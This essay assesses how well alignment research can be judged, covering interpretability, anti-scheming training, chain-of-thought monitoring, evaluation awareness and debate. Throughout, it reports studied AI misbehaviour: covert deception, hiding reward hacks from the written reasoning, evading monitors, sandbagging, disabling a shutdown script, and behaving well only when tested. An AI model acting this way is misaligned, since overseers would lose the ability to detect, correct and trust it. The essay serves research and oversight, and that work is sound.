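In April 2025 Amodei set a goal that developers could use, writing that Anthropic aimed to reach "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, an "MRI for AI". He called the 30 million features Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet a significant step, but thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, which would make 30 million about 3%. He also conceded that a list of concepts and circuits does not directly show how to reduce risk.

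It is difficult to tell whether tools detect most of a model's faults without knowing how many faults it has. Suppose auditors know of 20 faults and their tools detect 15 of them, or 75%. If the model has another 20 undiscovered faults, the true figure is 37.5%. Auditors can get a known total by planting faults, but then they only learn how well the tools detect the faults somebody thought of planting.

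The tools have improved since Amodei wrote. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that an Anthropic team used English descriptions of activations to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which the team corroborated with other methods. In a separate benchmark, where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, agents that could read the descriptions beat the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is progress towards Amodei's goal, but success on a planted fault does not show what share of all faults auditors would find.

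In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a smaller advance, an improved tool for reading which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. On their own evaluations, it recovered the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. Results like this are easy to compare with last year's but much harder to convert into a percentage of model problems.

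For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team now concentrates more on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Another is that developers need to explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI models on outside systems, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

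This could mean that the tools have become good enough to use on urgent problems, or that the field is retreating from its long-term plan. Lindsey mostly describes a growing need for the work, which fits either reading because the need would exist even if the tools were mediocre. Anthropic has either a few weeks or about a year left to reach Amodei's target, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year.

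### Medium reliability

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once accepted the argument that overseers have to look inside a system because a deceptive one can tell them whatever they want to hear but will struggle to fake its own internal computation. He agrees that outward behaviour is an unreliable guide, but he thinks interpretability is unreliable too, because its tools make errors and nobody has the true answer to check them against. Proving that deception is absent is especially hard, because a researcher who understands 99% of a model could still miss deception in the other 1%.

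Nanda still sees a use for the work. He told Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview recorded in July 2025, that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be incredibly helpful as part of a set of safeguards. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 20% of harmful plans, and an internal probe also misses 20%. Together they miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of plans if their errors are independent, but the probe adds nothing if it misses the same plans as the monitor.

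On this view, a mediocre tool can be valuable progress if it makes different mistakes from existing safeguards. Researchers can test this more easily than reliability against a future superintelligence, because they can run the tool and the existing safeguards on the same cases and count the mistakes they share. According to Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead", and Nanda has moved from expecting a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one. Whether a funder should see that change as good news depends on what they wanted the field to achieve.

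### Success on tasks

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, announced in December 2025 that the team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It did so partly because sparse autoencoders had performed worse than simple probes in the experiments on harmful requests. The team now starts a project with a goal for future AI, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on a current model that stands in for the goal, and tries the simplest methods first. The team counts success on the proxy task as progress.

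The team adopted this rule after a frustrating year. In the first half of 2024 it got its autoencoders to reconstruct activations more accurately, without knowing what the added accuracy would let anyone do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda says he does not think he learned much in that time. He wants findings to be useful as well as true, and points out that true findings are not always useful.

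The team's favourite example is the investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well partly because it recognised tests. Its measured rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%. Investigators took the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to roughly 8%. DeepMind says this pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years. It also says the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness and not alignment, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's conclusion that awareness explained only part of the improvement.

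DeepMind says that this kind of work is not really mechanistic interpretability, and that the label is unimportant. In another of its examples, the researchers did not look inside the model. In some tests Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and changed the prompt to say that shutdown did. It then complied every time. This is good research, and it probably prevented a false alarm. But if such results count towards the field's record, the record can improve without researchers understanding networks any better. DeepMind writes that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach.

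In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argued that requiring a route to impact in advance steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would change. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. DeepMind concedes that its approach may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and says its team disagrees about how much purely curiosity-driven research to allow. The team wants results within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility of human-level AI in two to five years. Someone who expects human-level AI later has less reason to rate a slow project poorly because it has not yet helped with a task.

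Proxy tasks can also mislead. DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss any real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that endorses the pragmatic turn, raises the same worry as its main reservation. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* goes further and argues that researchers who measure both understanding and task performance will end up pursuing only task performance.

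### The case that there has been no return

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reach the harshest verdict in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They describe the returns on more than a decade of work as "roughly nonexistent" and recommend spending less on it. They judge a method by whether it survives later scrutiny and helps people understand or control the behaviour of large models. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps, labels for BERT's neurons and sparse autoencoders. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months identifying components that seemed to perform one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

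They also argue that the whole aim may be mistaken. A large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If the explanation captured everything important, they say, somebody could presumably build a far smaller model. If it leaves out rare cases, it misses the ones that are often dangerous. This is a strong argument against hoping to summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but it has little force against a local claim, which has to explain only one behaviour on a stated range of inputs.

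The article's survey of the evidence is one-sided. When researchers randomised a model's weights in a 2018 test, the saliency maps from guided backpropagation barely changed, but those from plain gradients did change, as they should. The article writes as if saliency maps in general had failed. It also leaves out partial successes of the kind that DeepMind lists, such as the discovery that models plan ahead. The newsletter edition says that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, while the version on the AI Frontiers website correctly says that it had deprioritised sparse autoencoders, which are only one method. A reader of the newsletter would have thought that a leading laboratory had given up on the field, seven months before DeepMind announced a narrower change of plan.

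Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without explaining each part. Hendrycks has worked on it himself, so he is comparing other people's approach with his own. Their preference also makes it harder to judge whether the field has progressed, because representation engineering studies a model's internals and many people would call it interpretability. The method that worked on Sonnet 4.5 is closely related to it, so that result can be counted either as a success for the field or as evidence that the field's main programme was a detour.

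### Adding findings together

A small result from Anthropic shows how little the disagreement depends on whether findings are correct. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each. It got them all right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They found one feature, related to refusal, that kept parts of the model from attending to the correct answer, and turning it down raised accuracy to 93%. By the same formula as for patching, the recovery is

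(93 − 48.1) / (100 − 48.1) = 0.87

The team asks readers to treat this result as they would a preliminary one shared at a lab meeting. But suppose somebody repeats the experiment on new questions and the result holds up. None of the people discussed above has scored it, so the middle column below and most of the last one are inferred from what they say they value.

| Yardstick | Refusal feature in Haiku | Steering Sonnet 4.5 |
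|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's market | Nothing, since inhibition was a familiar idea in 2006 | Nothing, since it decoded no new pattern |
| *If Anyone Builds It* | A tiny step | A tiny step |
| Amodei's target | A little, as it explains a known behaviour | A lot, as it exposed a problem that tests had missed |
| Google DeepMind's proxy tasks | Some, as a prediction that came true | A lot |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Little, until it works on other models and formats | A success for their preferred approach |

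No further experiment on Haiku would make these judges agree, because all of them could accept the result in full.

They would also have to decide how to count findings that later work qualifies. In the interview with Wiblin, Nanda said that the edit in the Eiffel Tower study had apparently added the new fact so strongly that it drowned out the old one, rather than replacing it. If someone wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, an edited model could answer Rome. Nanda still thinks highly of the study, and the model's directions to Rome remain evidence that it connects facts in a structured way. A careful historian could record the study as a success, a failure or half of each.

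Yudkowsky's stronger statement may still hold for large enough progress. If researchers worked out how a language model talks like a person, and used the explanation to predict when it would lie, the market would resolve to "yes" and every other judge in the table would probably have to raise their score. The field's results since 2023 have been much smaller than that, and people can agree on each of these smaller results while disagreeing about whether the field has progressed.

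## Judging methods that train or test behaviour

Much alignment work outside interpretability either trains models to behave better or measures how they behave, and a funder can check more of it than premise 2 of Yudkowsky's argument suggests. That premise is that researchers cannot test many alignment claims outside interpretability before those claims matter. If a grantee reports that a model acted deceptively in 13% of test cases before some training and in 0.4% afterwards, anyone with the models and the tests can repeat the measurement. It is harder to check a further claim that the model has become more honest.

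### Training on feedback

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning, in which people, or another model following written guidelines, score the chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more common. For longer tasks, the grader is often a program that examines the finished work. A funder can check the immediate result by showing new raters unlabelled answers from before and after training and counting how often they prefer the later ones. That count measures approval, but the grantee infers from it that the model does what people want, which is wrong wherever an answer looks better than it is.

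Penalties for bad behaviour don't necessarily help. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for finishing its task and loses some whenever a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. To put invented numbers on this, suppose finishing is worth 10 points and getting caught costs 10. The agent finishes 50% of the time if it obeys the rule and 90% of the time if it breaks it, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. The average rewards are

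obeying: 0.5 × 10 = 5

breaking: 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 7

Training therefore favours breaking the rule, and will until the monitor catches at least 40% of violations. Someone who sees only the monitor's reports can't tell an agent that has stopped breaking the rule from one that has learned to evade the monitor. Baum argues that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evasion. This argument concerns incentives and doesn't show how often agents learn to evade monitors in real training.

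A related problem, reward-seeking, is easier to measure. A model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so more tests of the same kind can't separate them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

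| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Both versions came from training aimed only at capability, before any safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The gap is more informative than either percentage because both sets of documents made the early version more honest, perhaps just by bringing up the subject. As a check, the team tried the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat its graders. That model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

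This is a good experiment by the standards this report applied to circuits. It changes one thing, compares the result with that of an opposite change, and tests the method on a model with a known fault, without examining activations. Its result is a local claim, but the researchers also think reward-seeking will probably increase in future models, which is a forecast and needs separate evidence.

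*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) shows that ordinary-looking training can widen the gap between a model's supervised and unsupervised behaviour. The researchers made a model that complied more when it believed someone was supervising it, then trained it further with a reward that gave no credit for scheming. The gap still grew, in four separate runs. Compliance earned the reward, so training strengthened whatever reasoning had led to compliance, including "they are watching". A funder who saw only that rewards were rising would have had no reason to suspect this. The researchers had picked scenarios in which that reasoning was common, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

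### Training against scheming

OpenAI and Apollo Research made the best-known attempt to train deception out of models directly, which OpenAI summarises in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. Current models rarely keep up such a plan for long, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Drawing conclusions about scheming from the results therefore requires an inference.

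Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, explained the training in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). It began with the released versions of o3 and o4-mini and had four steps:

1. The researchers gave each model up to a page of rules, such as taking no covert actions and reporting conflicts to a human. They added tasks that it could finish only by secretly breaking a restriction.
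2. They kept the attempts in which the model both acted honestly and gave the rules as its reason.
3. They trained the model to imitate those attempts without showing it the rules, so that it would learn to recall them.
4. They used reinforcement learning on similar tasks, scoring only what the model did and ignoring what it wrote in its reasoning.

The training also included near-identical tasks that the model could finish honestly. Without them, a model that refused everything would have got full marks.

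The tests were much more varied than the training. Different researchers had independently built the 26 evaluations, which contained more than 180 scenarios. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction in both. Hobbhahn said the training generalised a little better than he had expected. In the remaining failures, he and his colleagues found that the model sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes cited them and lied anyway. In rare cases it made up a rule that it should lie.

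Six people spent several full days reading the models' reasoning and counted a case only if the reasoning made the deceptive intent plain. A looser standard would have roughly doubled the numbers. The strict standard helps avoid exaggerating the "before" figure, but it could make the "after" figure too low. If training made a model less likely to write down its intent, the count would miss some covert actions that the model still took. The third step did train the model on selected reasoning, and Hobbhahn acknowledged that this puts some pressure on what the model writes. A funder could also ask for the looser count, which depends only on actions.

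The researchers also tried conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, in which the model might, for example, claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two sets of tests used different methods and aren't directly comparable, and says it does not fully understand why the second reduction was smaller. One possible reason is that the models could tell they were being tested.

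Training made the models more likely to write that someone was testing their alignment or honesty. They did so in about 5% of cases after training, which for o3 was at least double the earlier rate. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they inserted them, so recognising a test was one cause of the good behaviour.

o3's covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points. Even if every case in that 5% would otherwise have ended in a covert action, the models' remarks about being tested could explain at most 5 of those points. Hobbhahn also thought that awareness very likely did not account for the whole drop. But a model might recognise a test without saying so, and the 5-point limit does not cover such cases.

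During a stretch of capability training with no safety component, the share of cases in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, so most of this awareness did not come from the anti-scheming training. It will probably be more common in future tests, whether or not anyone trains against scheming.

A funder who had paid for this study would have solid evidence that these two models take far fewer covert actions on a wide range of tests they had not trained on. The evidence about real use is weaker, since the models improved least on the most realistic test, and the evidence about more capable models is weaker still. Hobbhahn described the study as the easy case, because nobody had told or trained the models to resist. OpenAI itself points out that a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that hides it better.

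### Reading the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of problems. This takes little effort and is often informative, and the anti-scheming study relied on it throughout. The reader measures what the text mentions and has to infer from that why the model acted.

A model's written reasoning can be hard to read even if nothing is hidden in it. Hobbhahn and his colleagues had access to o3's reasoning for about six months. The model used words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" in senses nobody could determine, skipped connecting words, and once digressed to write a poem. The longest transcript was about the length of *Macbeth*. A model might consider deceiving someone, then several unrelated matters, then act, so the reader has to guess which thought led to the action.

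In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied how metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised when the task doesn't mention scoring or supervision, changed during o3's training. As training went on, the model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever might be checking its work, which the researchers noticed only after extensive manual review. A monitor that searched for the word "grader" would have missed these passages. People can also disagree about what counts as metagaming. A sceptical reply, *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, questions whether it occurred in the published transcripts.

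Two of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tasks show how ambiguous an improvement can be. One tempts the model to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and o3's release, metagaming on this task fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to act well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader. They say they are still working on how to tell these apart. In the other task, the model learns that a high score on a quiz would stop its deployment. Metagaming on this task rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, despite the safety training in between.

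It is much clearer what happened in a case Google published in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google wanted less reward hacking, but a model can also avoid such a penalty by not mentioning the hacks in its reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's full safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

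These percentages are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, of which it discussed 89 and did not mention 11. If the 26% rise in tell-tale features means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, of which it discussed 80 and did not mention 46. On that assumption, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while discussed ones fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop in wording would have been badly misleading about both changes.

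As a control, Google did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

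This is weaker evidence against reading a model's reasoning than it may seem. Before the pressure took effect, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, a rate many safety tools would be unlikely to match. But the measure was reliable only while training did not affect it, and Google could tell that it had failed only by also checking the solutions themselves. A funder can ask a grantee who reports cleaner reasoning for a second measure too.

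### Behavioural safety tests

The cheapest safety tests are questionnaires. One asks a model to imagine it is babysitting and to choose between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that such tests lack construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An extraversion questionnaire has construct validity if people who score highly also behave in an extraverted way.

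Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that inferring an AI model's behaviour from its questionnaire answers requires two assumptions. The model's answers to short descriptions have to match what it does as an agent, with tools and a stream of real messages and files. Its behaviour also has to carry over from the tested situations to others. In a questionnaire, the model reads that it is about to be replaced and could copy itself, while an agent might have to work this out from an email among others about lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. A grantee could help settle it by testing the same model on the same situations, both by questionnaire and as an agent, and reporting how well the results agree.

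Realistic tests with agents avoid the first problem, but only until the agent recognises them as tests. In January 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the model's system card that Ivanov quotes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that Apollo declined to give a verdict on the model's alignment, because the model said so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable. Funders should want evaluators who will do this, because one who always produces a verdict is probably not checking whether the test worked.

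Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently, though. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the mixed evidence. In one study, making models more or less aware of a test changed their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing remarks about testing had at most small effects on open models' answers. Testers therefore have to measure the effect in each model, as Anthropic did when it suppressed features related to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

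Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't show how often it notices a test. The news site Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of Apollo's samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have noticed fewer tests or just mentioned fewer of them. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had raised a similar complaint about Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, because Anthropic had counted only spontaneous remarks in one of its evaluations. Nostalgebraist asked how anyone would know if the model were faking throughout.

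Records of real use can partly show whether a model behaves well only in tests, because such a model should behave worse elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent in samples of live traffic. Low rates like this are reassuring about current use, but less so about rare, high-stakes situations, which a sample of ordinary traffic may not contain.

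It is also unclear whether methods that work on current models will work on more capable ones. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* defends working on current models. The team thinks these are probably similar enough to the systems that will substantially speed up AI research that alignment progress has a good chance of carrying over. The team could partly test this by predicting how well its methods will work on the next generation of models and publishing how accurate the predictions were, though that would not settle Yudkowsky's worry about the first system able to defeat its makers.

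### What a failed test can settle

Despite all this, behavioural tests regularly produce results that people can act on. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model reportedly disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, so shelving it was presumably expensive.

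The company could act on those results without knowing which circuit was responsible or what the model ultimately wanted. One clear case of deception is enough to show that a model sometimes deceives people. (Not quite every failure is clear. A model may take the scenario for fiction, or recognise the test and guess wrongly what the testers want. But the developer has a concrete transcript to investigate.)

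A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. If a model gets through *n* independent trials without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean trials, that limit is 1%. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 300 about 97% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the model can't tell the difference, which evaluation awareness puts in doubt.

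OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after the tests had stopped its predecessor. Outsiders can be fairly sure that the predecessor had a problem, but they have less reason to be sure that the successor doesn't, particularly if its developers kept adjusting it until it passed the same tests.

Attacks on safeguards are the clearest example of findings outside interpretability that anyone can check. Suppose a grantee claims that a certain prompt gets a certain model to give instructions its filters should block. The funder can have someone run the prompt 50 times and ask an expert whether the instructions would work. This is as checkable as any claim about a circuit, and easier to understand. If the safeguard fails in 30 of 50 attempts, it has failed whatever the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI has put $500,000 behind a public red-teaming challenge, in which outsiders look for faults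 in models, including scheming. But a safeguard that nobody has broken yet is another case of a passed test, and that result depends as much on who tried to break it as on the safeguard itself.

### Whether looking inside avoids these problems

Supporters of interpretability hope that a deceptive model has less control over its activations than over its words. OpenAI similarly argues that because good behaviour can come from good or bad motives, researchers will probably need tools that reveal a model's motives as well as its inputs and outputs.

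There is some evidence that such tools can work. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An evaluator would want to do the same with Opus 4.6. But Hua and colleagues had created the difference themselves, so they knew what the model did with real users and could tell when the adjustment had succeeded.

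Heidari and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on six open models in which nobody had planted anything. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference in activations between the two as a direction, then scored each new prompt by how far its activations pointed that way. At each model's best layer, the score separated real conversations from an honesty benchmark at above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5.

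The models hardly ever said they were being tested. A separate judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of answers. Across prompts, the internal score barely correlated with what the models said. The strongest correlation was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. However, when the researchers pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side, the models they tried this on talked more about being tested.

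One reading is that the models often recognise tests without mentioning it and the probe detects this, which is what an auditor needs. The other is that the probe partly picks up differences in style or subject between benchmark questions and real people's messages. The intervention shows that the direction can make a model talk about tests, but not that the model uses it to recognise them. Nobody has an independent record of what the models "knew", so Heidari and colleagues have to interpret the probe's numbers, much as Apollo's staff had to interpret the odd words in o3's transcripts.

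Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that training a model against probes may teach it to avoid detection, just as training against its written reasoning may. Google's accident provided a measurement of this effect for written reasoning, and the same experiment would be useful for probes. A funder could pay for it, since interpretability would have a real advantage if activations turned out to be harder to disguise than text. Until then, it is best to treat a probe as one more imperfect measure. This is close to Nanda's view that internal tools can be worth having even with medium reliability.

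When the claims are sorted by scope, the two kinds of work look much more alike than the names of the fields suggest.

| Kind of claim | About behaviour | About internals |
|---|---|---|
| Local | This prompt gets past this model's filter | These activations push this model towards this answer |
| Tool | This training reduces covert actions across models | This probe detects deception across models |
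| Safety | This model will be honest in use | This model has no hidden goals |

Anyone with access to the model can check both claims in the top row. Checking either claim in the middle row takes many models, strong baselines and preferably some planted answers. Nobody can yet check either claim in the bottom row. The asymmetry that Yudkowsky noticed is therefore mostly between rows rather than columns. Premise 2 is right about the bottom row, but it doesn't describe alignment work outside interpretability as a whole.

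The columns still differ somewhat. Interpretability researchers can rerun a single input with one number changed, while Højmark and colleagues had to train two copies of a model to change one belief. Local findings may also make up a larger share of interpretability results. But a funder who judges work by its field alone could pay for an interpretability team's claim that a model has no hidden goals and turn down a jailbreak that anyone could reproduce in a minute.

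## Judging theoretical and conceptual alignment work

Some alignment researchers run no experiments. They prove theorems about idealised agents, design ways to supervise systems that nobody has built, or argue about how such systems might go wrong. Other mathematicians can check that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but this doesn't establish whether the assumptions describe any real AI. A funder can therefore be certain that a result is correct without knowing whether it is useful, which makes this the hardest alignment work to judge.

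### A theorem about debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that a person could supervise AIs more capable than herself by having two of them debate in front of her. Each AI is rewarded for winning, and she only has to decide who won. The researchers supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

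In a hypothetical game, two players take turns writing down a 0 or a 1 until they have 40 digits, and a simple rule then decides the winner. A judge wants to know whether the first player has a strategy that beats every reply. By brute force, she might have to check 2⁴⁰ sequences, about 1.1 trillion. Instead, she can let one AI defend "yes" by playing first and another defend "no" by playing second. If both play perfectly, the first AI wins exactly when "yes" is correct, and the judge only has to apply the rule to the 40 digits they wrote.

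Computer scientists can turn any question in a very large class, called PSPACE, into a game like this. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.) The theorem is:

*If both debaters play perfectly and the judge can do only a modest amount of computing, debates of modest length can settle every question in PSPACE, and no others.*

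If she instead reads a single AI's case for "yes", she can settle only the questions in NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. Most computer scientists believe NP is much smaller than PSPACE.

Anyone who checks the proof can be sure that the theorem holds for every question in the class. No finding about a circuit is nearly as general, but the theorem assumes perfect players and a perfect judge. Perfect play may be beyond any computer people could build. If one AI presents a 1,000-step argument with one wrong step that neither AI can find, its opponent can't point out the error, and the judge may well accept the argument.

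The judge in the theorem also applies a fixed rule and never makes a mistake, while a person judging an argument about alignment has no such rule. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a giant team of average online gig workers who have to evaluate a new piece of string theory. He doubts they could do it, even if they split up the task and listened to AIs debating it. Finally, somebody has to turn the real question into a game whose ending the judge can check, and nobody knows how to do that for "Will this model be honest in use?"

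Experiments can help judge some theoretical work. A team can have one AI argue for the right answer to a question and another for a wrong one, then count how often a judge who doesn't already know the answer picks the right one. A high score would be evidence about those judges and AIs on that kind of question. The theorem is already proved, so the score wouldn't be evidence for it, but the theorem would deserve some credit for leading to the experiment.

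Carlsmith made a related point about formal work in a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*. He said that when alignment researchers use mathematics, it usually matters less than whether the formal system captures something important, and no formal method can check that. So funders can best check the mathematics, which is often not what makes the work valuable.

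### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

In his essay, Carlsmith asks whether AIs could safely take over alignment research. The answer depends partly on whether people can recognise good research, so his essay is also useful to a funder who reads work by humans. He divides research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example outside alignment | Example in alignment |
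|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a score improved | Reducing a model's error at predicting text | Reducing how often a model cheats its grader |
| Normal science | Ask whether the experiment was sound, the predictions came true or the mathematics is correct | Biology | Testing whether auditors can find a planted objective |
| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Philosophy | Describing a danger that nobody can test for yet |

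He expects people to judge normal science fairly well because they have done so before, with clear progress and wide agreement among experts. He credits this to experiments, which keep correcting people's ideas, and to formal methods such as proof. Fields without them seem to do worse. Even physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions. By this comparison, experimental alignment research is in a strong position, because its experiments are well controlled and run at computer speed.

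Conceptual researchers think, argue and arrive at a view, but they have no known answer to check it against. Carlsmith thinks the record of philosophy, futurism and political debate is weak, because people in these fields keep disagreeing about the same things. He still sees some value in it, since philosophers often agree on which papers are good even when they disagree about the conclusions. This would let a funder pick out well-argued work, but it wouldn't show which conclusions are true.

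Carlsmith defines conceptual research by the checks available, not by how deep the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual breakthrough, but he does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. He does count the original debate proposal, because it came out before anyone could test it properly. He adds that it would have been empirical research if the experiments had been possible at the time. A funder can therefore ask anyone making a conceptual proposal what would have to exist before it could be tested, and how soon that is likely.

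A paper on debate can fall into two of Carlsmith's categories at once, because proving a result is normal science but choosing what to prove is conceptual. Funders can't avoid conceptual work by paying only for experiments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major untestable conceptual advances, but he assumes that getting from there to safe superintelligence will need a lot of conceptual work. Even the argument that a particular system is safe to use is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many experimental results into one judgement of risk.

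### Using experiments to improve judgement

Carlsmith proposes using the research that people judge well to get better at judging the rest. If AIs can take over experimental alignment research, they can run large numbers of experiments on methods of evaluation. He suggests several that people could try already:

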